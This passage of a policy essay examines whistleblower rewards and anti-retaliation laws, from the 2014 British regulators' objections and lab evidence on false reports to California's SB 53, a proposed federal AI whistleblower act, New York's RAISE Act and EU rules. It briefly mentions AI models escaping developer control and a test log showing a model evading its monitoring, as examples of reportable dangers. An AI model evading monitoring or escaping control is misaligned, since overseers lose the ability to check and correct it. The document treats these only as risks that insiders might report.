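Two British financial regulators studied the American award programmes in 2013 and advised Parliament not to copy them. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. A parliamentary commission on banking standards had asked for research into whether American incentives worked. In autumn 2013 staff from both regulators visited the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Justice Department and lawyers on both sides of whistleblower cases. The FCA also lent the SEC a member of staff to study how it ran its awards.

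### What the regulators told Parliament

The regulators published their conclusions in July 2014 in a short note, the FCA and PRA's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014). They expected rewards to increase neither the number nor the quality of disclosures, and they listed six hazards:

- opportunists might pass on rumours or public information and damage innocent people's reputations;
- traders might lure others into a crime in order to report it;
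- a court might doubt a witness who stood to gain from the case;
- rewards would pay people for doing what was arguably already their duty;
- whistleblowers would want certainty of payment, but regulators would not want to pay for poor information;
- the public might resent seeing millions go to people in well-paid jobs.

They added that the American programmes were complex and costly to run, generated large legal fees and might weaken firms' own reporting systems. Every British organisation they consulted, including groups that represent whistleblowers, opposed rewards.

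The two regulators' most durable argument was that paying whistleblowers a share of fines would give nothing to nearly all of them. Fewer than 1% of the whistleblowing cases that reached the regulators ended in a financial penalty. Most led supervisors to raise the problem with the firm. Whistleblowers had also told the regulators that they wanted better protection for all rather than large payments for a few. The argument is even stronger for AI safety, where the best response to a warning is often another test or a delayed release rather than a fine.

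### The dispute over the evidence

The regulators also wrote that there was "no empirical evidence" that American incentives brought in more or better reports. The SEC's programme was still young and had made only a handful of awards by then. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales had published evidence from health care four years earlier.

Theo Nyreröd and the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo have answered the common objections to rewards in several papers. In *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* (2021), they complained that even important institutions had made claims without empirical evidence. They called statements like the Bank of England's "at best problematic and at worst incorrect", according to Whistleblower Network News.

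Stephen Kohn's campaign group, the National Whistleblower Center, published a longer rebuttal, *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018). Kohn and his colleagues pointed out that the regulators had said the Justice Department could pay foreign-bribery awards, a power that belonged to the SEC. They also counted 438 tips to the SEC from the United Kingdom between 2011 and 2017, more than from any other foreign country. Britons were evidently willing to use a programme that paid, though the count does not show that they were motivated by the money. The rebuttal is weaker where it relies heavily on American officials praising their own programmes. It also repeats a report that the British visitors declined to spend a week watching the SEC at work, but omits that an FCA employee was on secondment there.

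The FCA's whistleblowing cases rose by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 even though it paid no rewards, so a rise in tips alone would not have shown that rewards work.

The PRA continued to oppose rewards. Its chief executive, Woods (2018), replied to Kohn in *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report* that views on rewards reflect local legal, political and social norms. He added that the size of the resulting fines is the wrong measure of whistleblowing rules, because the aim is for people to feel able to speak up.

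### False and malicious reports

In naming their first hazard, the regulators assumed that money would attract people with nothing true to report, but they gave no figures for how often this happens. Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, reply that there is little or no evidence of widespread fabrication, and that liars risk perjury charges and defamation suits. They add that American whistleblower lawyers, who typically take about 30% of an award, screen out weak cases. But their source on fabrication is a report by Kohn's group. An agency can also receive many useless reports without anyone forging evidence, as the SEC did from the two people who sent it thousands of tips.

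Researchers can count false accusations directly in a laboratory because they know whether anyone did wrong. Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, counted them in a game that 147 students at the University of Hamburg played for real money in groups of three. A "manager" could steal, which gained the manager 50 points and cost a third player 90. An "employee" saw the choice and could report it. Any report cost the manager 10 points for an investigation, and a guilty manager also paid a fine of 60. The manager could then invest in the employee, which benefited both, or take up to 30 points from the employee.

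Wallmeier varied the protection that employees received. Under "immunity", the manager could not take points from an employee who had reported, whether or not the report was true. Under "anonymity", the manager learned of the report only after deciding how to treat the employee.

| Employee's protection | Reported a real theft | Accused an innocent manager | Managers who stole |
|---|---|---|---|
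| None | 72% | 13% | 41% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% |

Protecting employees led to more truthful reports and less theft, but also to more false reports. Immunity had clear effects, but the effects of anonymity alone were too small to rule out chance. When employees had both protections, so few managers stole that about six in seven reports were false, compared with about one in five when employees had neither.

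Nobody in this experiment received a reward. Employees lied because a report could protect them from a manager who might take their points, and a false report carried no penalty. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could have the same motive to make a complaint. Loss compensation has this weakness too, so a fund that repays anyone who loses a job after raising a safety concern should check the concern as well as the loss.

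False reports can also make true ones less useful. Wallmeier describes an earlier experiment by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in which protecting whistleblowers led to so many false reports that each report became weaker evidence of wrongdoing, and more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations. The economists Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo conclude from a theoretical model in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that larger rewards require tougher penalties for lying and courts that seldom make mistakes.

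Those conditions are hard to meet for AI safety. A bank record can prove a payment, but "this model was not safe to release" is a judgement that an insider can sincerely hold and still get wrong. Perjury law punishes deliberate lies but does little about exaggeration. Beri and Baker (2026) note in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that breaches of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and that an employee may struggle to tell whether a system counts as high-risk before anyone has used it. A payer can reduce the problem by paying for facts that someone else can check, such as which tests the company ran, for how long and with what results, and by leaving the conclusion to independent experts.

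### Entrapment and delay

The regulators imagined a trader who draws a colleague into an insider-dealing plot and then reports it for the reward. They cited no actual case, and American limits on paying people who planned the wrongdoing reduce the incentive to do this.

Entrapment would look different at an AI company, where testers are supposed to provoke bad behaviour from models. A determined tester can build a scenario so contrived that almost any model will fail it. If someone offers money for evidence of dangerous behaviour, a tester could produce it in this way without breaking any rule. The payer would need to see the whole test, including the instructions the model received and how many attempts it took to get the alarming result.

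A more ordinary worry is that whistleblowers will delay reporting. When an award is a percentage of the sanction, a whistleblower gains by letting a fraud grow, and a minimum sanction such as the SEC's $1 million is another reason to wait. Nyreröd and Spagnolo answer that waiting is risky because a colleague may report first and take most of the money. The SEC also discourages waiting by reducing awards for unreasonable delay. Those reductions confirm that some people wait, but not that they do so to increase the award.

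Insiders at an AI company may not hurry to report a problem before their colleagues do if only three or four people know about it and each knows that the others are reluctant to talk. A fixed payment would work better there than a percentage, because it would not grow with the harm. But if the payer demands strong proof, an insider might still hold back an early warning until the evidence is good enough to earn the money.

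### Going around the company

The available figures suggest that most whistleblowers try their employer first, although companies and regulators often object that rewards lead employees to take problems to the government when a manager could have fixed them sooner. Nyreröd and Spagnolo cite one finding that 83% of SEC whistleblowers had first reported internally, and a review of False Claims Act suits in which 113 of 126 whistleblowers had first gone to a supervisor.

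These figures are reassuring but incomplete. They leave out employees whose managers solved the problem, and they cannot show how many more people would have spoken to a manager if no reward had been available.

The objection also depends on internal channels working. Wells Fargo, the American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, received about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming its sales incentives. Its regulator found that the bank had missed several chances to act from 2010 onwards, and the fraud became widely known only in 2016. Volkswagen praised compliance with the law in its code of conduct while building cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. The two OpenAI employees whose warning the House Democrats described also raised it internally, without success.

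Supporters of rewards sometimes overstate how dangerous internal reporting is. Whistleblower Network News reported that over 90% of whistleblowers who face retaliation reported internally, while only 5% of retaliation cases result from external reports. But if most whistleblowers go to their employer first, most retaliation will follow internal reports even if external reports are just as risky.

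Often only the company can fix an AI safety problem quickly, because nobody else can retrain the model or stop its release. A payment scheme could therefore count an earlier internal complaint in a whistleblower's favor, as the SEC does when it sets the award percentage. But it should not require one, since a complaint may reveal the whistleblower's identity before any outside protection applies.

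### What payment does to a witness

The regulators feared that a court would doubt a whistleblower who stood to profit, and that a prosecution relying on that person would then fail. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on whether the whistleblower is paid for information or for testimony.

In the United States, it is a federal crime to give or promise a witness anything of value "for or because of" testimony under oath. A party may cover a witness's travel and lost working time and pay an expert a reasonable fee, but may not pay an ordinary witness for evidence. English solicitors may not offer a witness any benefit that depends on the evidence or the outcome of the case, since that would give the witness a motive to say whatever produces the rewarded result.

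Statutory awards are lawful because Congress authorised them and because they pay for original information. A whistleblower can earn an SEC award without appearing in court. Someone who sues under the False Claims Act is a party to the case, and parties may testify even though they hope to win money. American courts have also let the government offer witnesses things that a private person could not. In *United States v. Singleton* (1999), for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the ban on paying for testimony does not stop prosecutors from offering a witness leniency.

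If someone has bought a witness's testimony, a defence lawyer can ask the judge to exclude it, and the payer may face prosecution. If the payment is a lawful award, the witness can testify, but the lawyer will use the money to suggest bias. Suppose the engineer in the earlier SEC example tells a jury that her company never ran its security tests. The company's lawyer can ask what she stands to gain, and the jury will hear that it could be $3.6 million. The judge may also tell the jury to treat her evidence with particular care.

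Hiding the payment would be worse. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), prosecutors had not told the defence about contracts that promised money to two important witnesses. The US Supreme Court ruled that a conviction cannot stand if prosecutors withheld evidence of bias and there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result.

American competition officials raised the same worry about rewards for exposing cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Nyreröd and Spagnolo propose paying the first person who reports a cartel and having a second participant testify in exchange for immunity or leniency but no money.

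This could work at an AI company if several people saw the same test results. Logs and emails would also help, because a jury does not need to trust the person who pointed investigators to them. But if the dispute is over whether a test was good enough, the case may depend on the whistleblower's judgement, which the defence could easily attack by pointing to a large payment. Unpaid colleagues or outside experts would then have to examine the same records and reach their own conclusions. A private donor should be especially careful, because no statute authorises the payment. Promising an insider money on condition that she testifies, or that the company loses, comes close to buying evidence.

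### The cost of sorting tips

The regulators called the American system complex and therefore costly. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019) roughly estimated its running cost per tip. They assumed that everyone in the whistleblower offices of the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, earned their agency's top salary, and divided the total salaries by the number of tips.

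| Agency | Office staff cost per tip | Money recovered or sanctions imposed per tip |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | $590 | $30,664 |
| SEC | $2,263 | $60,498 |

Even if the agencies would have made 90% of these recoveries without whistleblowers, the remaining 10% would exceed the staff costs. But the estimate leaves out what accused companies spend on their defence. It also leaves out the investigators and lawyers who turn a tip into a case, who probably cost much more than the staff who receive it. The estimate is therefore evidence against the narrow claim that whistleblower offices are expensive, but weaker evidence about the cost of the whole system.

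An AI safety office could not defend its budget in this way. Its staff would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether a worrying test result mattered, and people with that knowledge are expensive to hire. Many useful tips would bring in no money, so the office would have to justify its cost by the harm it prevented, which is much harder to measure.

### Does money weaken the moral motive?

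Crowding out happens when an offer of money for doing something weakens a person's moral reason for doing it. The British regulators did not raise this concern in 2014, but it has since become a standard objection to rewards. It matters for AI insiders because many seem to act from conviction. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of 30 well-known whistleblowing cases across many industries. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used an official procedure that could have paid them. Famous whistleblowers may be unusually principled, or good at appearing so, but principled people are the ones an offer of money could deter.

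The best evidence of crowding out comes from a field experiment in Afghanistan, reported in Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*. Fiorin asked employees of the education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He randomly varied whether a report of absence earned money and whether it seemed likely to have consequences. Among employees who had seen examples of the penalties their colleagues might face, 15% reported an absence when they were offered no payment, and fewer did when they were offered one. Fiorin concludes that people dislike being paid to harm others.

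The reward was only about $1.30, and Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that crowding out is a problem with small rewards. They cite an experiment by Feldman and Lobel (2010) in which a $1,000 reward slightly reduced people's willingness to report, while a $1 million reward increased it. Among people who felt no strong moral duty to report, a low reward was less effective than offering protection or imposing a legal duty. The smallest possible SEC award is about $100,000, far above the amounts that backfired.

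Most laboratory studies also find that rewards increase reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested whether rewards and public approval influenced employees who could report a fraud. Rewards made them more likely to report, especially when the public could see the harm, and Wallmeier summarises the results as showing no substantial crowding out. Schmolke and Utikal found that rewards of 10 and 50 points both increased reporting. Farrar and colleagues (2019) found that a $56,000 reward made people more willing to report tax fraud.

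Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's paper as a literature review, but he mainly reports his own experiment and covers earlier work in about a page. He contrasts the results of Butler and her colleagues with Fiorin's and does not try to resolve the conflict.

The size of the reward is one possible explanation. Another is that Fiorin's subjects were informing on real colleagues who might suffer for it, while students in a laboratory fine a stranger a few euros and never meet again. The $1 million reward in Feldman and Lobel's experiment was hypothetical. Many AI researchers know one another socially, so an insider's report may harm friends as well as executives. A large award would probably bring more reports overall, but the experiments don't rule out that it would deter some of the most conscientious people.

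Nyreröd and Spagnolo add that anyone with moral objections can refuse the money. In 2016 a former Deutsche Bank employee turned down a large SEC award because he thought the agency had gone easy on the bank's executives. But a public refusal may not convince colleagues, who may assume that a whistleblower acted for the money once they learn it was on offer. Compensation for losses may cause less suspicion, since it does not leave the insider richer than before.

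### Britain begins to pay

Britain still allowed some rewards in 2014. Its competition authority had offered them for information about cartels since 2008, but capped them at £100,000 and published no data on the results. In 2019 the authority's chair called that limit "far too low", because it was unlikely to cover even the income a typical whistleblower would lose. The authority raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023.

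Nick Ephgrave then argued strongly for American-style rewards as director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest fraud and bribery cases. He thought the lack of incentives might be significantly reducing the number of leads his office received, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025).

The largest change came in tax. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, had long paid informants small sums at its discretion, with no published formula. It paid them a total of £852,438 in the year to March 2025, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *HMRC Whistleblower Reward Program*. In November 2025 HMRC published the terms of a much more generous Strengthened Reward Scheme, modelled on the IRS's.

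Under HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant can receive 15% to 30% of the tax HMRC collects because of the information, excluding penalties and interest. HMRC must collect at least £1.5 million, so the smallest reward under the formula is £225,000. Four such rewards would total £900,000, more than HMRC paid to all its informants in the year to March 2025. But payment is discretionary, and HMRC warns that it may come years after the report.

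Several of the scheme's rules deal with the hazards that the financial regulators had described:

- people who planned and started the tax avoidance or evasion get nothing;
- informants must not encourage anyone to commit a crime to get more information;
- informants must not try to find out more about the activity;
- HMRC does not pay for information it may already have or could have found through routine checks;
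- HMRC accepts anonymous reports but does not pay for them.

The scheme's approach to internal reporting is the opposite of what the regulators wanted. HMRC tells informants not to tell anyone about their report. This protects the investigation, since a company that learns of it could destroy records, but it also means that an employee cannot warn the employer before reporting to HMRC.

Some tax professionals have repeated the objections of 2014. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, warned that rewards could encourage vexatious or opportunistic reports and strain HMRC's ability to assess them. *Whistleblowing on serious tax fraud*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says that informants may report lawful tax planning because they cannot tell it from unlawful avoidance, and that HMRC may then investigate people who have done nothing wrong.

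HMRC has encouraged people to use the scheme. In *New support materials for Strengthened Reward Scheme for informants*, it announced a recorded webinar and a two-minute video for employees, relatives and friends of wealthy people and businesses. No results are known yet, and because tax investigations take so long, it may be years before anyone can tell whether the larger rewards brought in better information.

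An AI safety scheme could borrow some of these rules. Telling insiders not to search for more evidence would help keep them out of files they have no right to see, but it would also leave investigators with less evidence. HMRC's test for payment would be much harder to copy, because tax inspectors can eventually calculate how much a company owed and how much they collected, while no similar figure exists for a safety test that was too short.

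## AI whistleblower laws and bills, and the few that offer rewards

The whistleblower laws written for AI insiders forbid employers from punishing them, but do not offer the rewards that tax and securities informants can earn. California's laws matter most because most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. The state has a general protection for insiders who report a breach of the law and a newer, overlapping one for some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger.

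### What a California insider may report

*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) bars employers from punishing employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a boss, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so it protects a compliance officer from dismissal even where the SEC might refuse to pay that officer a reward.

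This did little to help someone worried about conduct that was dangerous but legal. SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), narrowed that gap from January 2026 by imposing duties on "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Any employee can report a breach of these duties and rely on section 1102.5 for protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

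If a large developer promises in its framework to test each model for four weeks before release, and managers cut that to four days, the company has broken California law and any employee may tell the state attorney general. But companies write their own frameworks, and an employee has much less to report if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers that don't involve breaking the law, but only if they come from "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with authority to address the issue. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines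 this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face breach might not have met this test. The listed harms include hacks by AI agents acting on their own, but the employees would have needed reason to expect a disaster on the required scale. They would have had a stronger claim if the weak monitoring also broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework.

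An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's lawyers' fees if the employee wins. Section 1102.5 adds a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee as compensation for retaliation, not as a reward for the tip. LawAI considers this penalty far too small to deter a large developer, since it would be at most 0.002% of the developer's annual revenue.

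Section 1102.5 does not stop a company from acting against an employee who discloses its trade secrets. SB 53's section on safety staff contains no such exception, so a safety tester may be better protected than an engineer who reports the same document. Neither law protects someone who goes to a journalist or to a private evaluator such as METR.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, send them monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. Those summaries could be the first official evidence of how many AI insiders come forward when they have legal protection but no prospect of payment.

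### The late changes to SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Early drafts also included board members and corporate officers, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, replaced this list with the narrow definition of a covered employee. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million in the final law. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the details of the amendments.

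Dropping contractors from SB 53 left a serious gap, because AI companies often use them to attack their own models and look for dangerous behaviour. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing concerning. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, telling the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would let more of them use the law unfairly against companies, which feared for their trade secrets. But SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to the government, and it exempts the government's copies from public-records requests, so his argument is weaker than it would be if the law protected leaks to the press.

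Some of the criticism of SB 53 goes too far, including the San Francisco Public Press's conclusion that the law generally protects people only after harm has occurred. An advocate it quoted said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But a covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic danger exists, and any employee can report a breach of SB 53 before anyone is hurt. The final law also lowered the number of people a critical risk must threaten to 50. The bill had required more than 100, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

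In practice, employees may not know whether they are covered. LawAI points out that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophic risk. A court may eventually decide, but employees have to choose before then whether to speak.

### The proposed federal act

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers industry by industry. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, describes the separate laws Congress has passed for industries such as nuclear energy and airlines. Employees of publicly traded AI companies may be protected if they report securities fraud, but no federal law covers AI safety warnings in general.

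Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system;
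- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, a member of Congress, or someone at the company with authority to act.

Under the danger standard, an insider would not have to predict 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI give the example of a model that can help someone build conventional explosives and carry out terrorist attacks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out conventional explosives, but the federal bill could cover a report about such a model if the company ignored the danger. The standard still excludes vague fears. A test log showing that a model can evade its monitoring describes a specific danger, but a belief that the company is moving too fast probably does not. Two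 LawAI researchers who favour the bill expect it not to protect disclosures to the media and watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative harms (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

Under the bill, an insider who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. The remedies include getting the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work could receive $1.2 million in back pay. This money would come from the employer as compensation for losses. The bill offers no award for the disclosure itself, so an insider who exposed a grave danger and kept her job would receive nothing.

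An insider could not sign away these rights, and an employer could not force the insider into private arbitration first. A former OpenAI employee who had signed the company's old exit agreement could still have warned the government about a safety problem. The bill would have helped Daniel Kokotajlo less, because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI publicly.

### Gaps in the federal bill

Under the bill's wording, insiders may have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded badly to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, that no comparable federal law imposes this double burden. A company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and say it had dealt with the problem. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers however the company responded.

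Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover people who work for outside evaluators. They would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. A researcher at an evaluator may discover that an AI company has published only its favourable test results, but she is neither an employee nor a contractor of that company. The bill appears to stop her own employer from dismissing her for telling a regulator, but it does not clearly stop the AI company from cutting off her access or ending its agreement with her employer. An evaluator that depends on such agreements therefore has reason to keep its staff quiet.

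The bill also does not specifically address equity. Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, which could be a senior employee's largest loss. They also find that the bill omits violations of state AI laws, threats to an employee's visa, and disclosures to the public after other channels have failed.

A company that retaliated would have to compensate the insider but would not pay a fine to the government. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. A penalty that large would probably make managers consult a lawyer before dismissing a whistleblower, but it would also make the bill harder to pass.

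### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and the bill tracker BillTrack50 listed no further action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

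The Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, seeking comments before introducing a formal bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. This could leave insiders worse off if it suspended the duties in SB 53, because a California employee cannot report a breach of a duty that no longer applies. The effect would depend largely on which state provisions Congress overrode and what replaced them.

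In July Obernolte and others introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Federal duties like these would give insiders more violations to report and would increase the fines that a future award programme could share with them.

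### New York's appeal to insiders

On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential online portal that also accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November she announced a unit to enforce the state's new AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

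The RAISE Act relies on New York's existing whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers contractors as well as employees, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. A tester in New York may therefore have better protection than someone doing the same work in California. Illinois has a similar standard for all employees. Neither New York's nor Illinois's whistleblower law pays for the information itself.

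Insiders can answer James's appeal at no cost, and an enforcement unit can receive their reports. But anonymous reporting makes protection against retaliation harder to use, because an employee who sues usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who made the report.

### The rules in the European Union

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. The AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect a year earlier. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those companies, has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025.

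The directive protects many people whom American laws leave out. It covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, provided they learned of the breach through their work. An outside evaluator would often qualify. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower.

The directive lets an insider go public if authorities have failed to act within a set period, usually three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. This comes close to the last demand in the Right to Warn letter, but it applies only to breaches of the EU laws the directive covers, so it does not protect an insider who publishes evidence of a danger that is legal.

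The EU's whistleblower directive lets member countries give whistleblowers financial assistance but does not require awards. It takes effect through each country's national laws. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office but would struggle to use French or Irish employment law against an American employer.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

One American bill would pay for tips about AI chip smuggling, though not about the safety of models. The United States restricts exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through companies in other countries. In April 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to reward people who expose the smugglers.

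The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run the programme. It would pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the fines it collected because of the tip, the same range the SEC pays. The awards would come from a fund filled by export-control fines, so Congress would not have to set aside new money each year. The bill would also forbid retaliation.

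Export controls suit this kind of award because investigators can check whether a restricted chip went to a forbidden buyer without a licence. Shipping papers, serial numbers and payment records can help to prove it. An insider does not have to persuade anyone that the chip was dangerous, since the government decided that when it wrote the rule.

The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For an illegal shipment of servers worth $50 million, the government could seek $100 million, and the whistleblower could earn $10 million to $30 million. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without the required licences. Under the proposed formula, a whistleblower whose tip led to that case would have earned $30 million to $90 million.

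A smuggler may be a shell company with no money by the time investigators arrive, which would leave little to share with a whistleblower. The bill would appeal more to someone who could expose an established chip seller or server maker. It would do little for an AI company's safety staff unless their employer was involved in smuggling.

Rewards may still motivate people whom legal protections don't cover. A US ban on retaliation means little to a warehouse manager in Singapore or Malaysia who sees servers leaving for China, but the prospect of several million dollars might persuade that person to risk reporting it.

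### Smaller fines for AI safety violations

The fines in state AI laws are much smaller. Only California's attorney general can enforce that state's law, seeking up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes certain false statements. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

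These limits would also cap any award paid as a percentage of the fine, although a company that broke several duties could owe more than one penalty.

The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. Fines of that size could support awards as large as those for reporting smuggled chips, but the EU has no programme to pay such awards.

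### Protect first or pay first?

Supporters of the federal bill mostly want Congress to protect whistleblowers first. Bullock and Arnold argue that a ban on retaliation places almost no burden on companies, since they only have to refrain from punishing people who lawfully report wrongdoing. They call it an efficient way to encourage whistleblowers, and it has support from both parties. An award programme would also need an agency to judge the tips, fines to fund the awards and rules about who qualifies. There is also an ethical case for starting with protection, because an award may tempt people to take a risk before the law can protect them from the consequences.

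In finance, Congress first banned retaliation against people who report fraud at listed companies, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and added SEC awards for whistleblowers eight years later. The early results of Sarbanes-Oxley support the view that protection is too weak without pay. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. An AI evaluator or contractor who isn't employed directly by the AI company could lose for a similar reason.

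Even a well-written ban on retaliation helps only after an employer has retaliated, and the employee then has to prove the employer's motive. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the decision had nothing to do with her objections. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove. A whistleblower award does not depend on proving motive, so it can help someone who loses their career and does not win a lawsuit.

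Bullock and Arnold's evidence gives some support to paying whistleblowers. To show how valuable insiders' information can be, they cite the more than $2.2 billion that the SEC had awarded to 444 whistleblowers. Those people could hope for an award as well as protection, so we can't infer from these figures that they would have come forward for protection alone.

Congress could introduce protection and awards together for people who report smuggled chips, because the agency, the violation and the fines already exist. For AI safety, there is a stronger case for starting with protection. Insiders need it whether or not anyone pays them, and a percentage award would give nothing to those who report a danger that breaks no law. But if the law didn't protect equity, senior staff would risk most of their wealth by reporting, and many would probably stay silent.

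## A proposed AI whistleblower office and the size of its rewards

Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND want governments to set up a whistleblower office for the AI industry. It would take tips, investigate them and pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, much as the SEC does for securities fraud. In a study published in March 2026, they examined 30 people who had exposed wrongdoing outside the AI industry between 1978 and 2020, to learn what might persuade insiders to use such an office.

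### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

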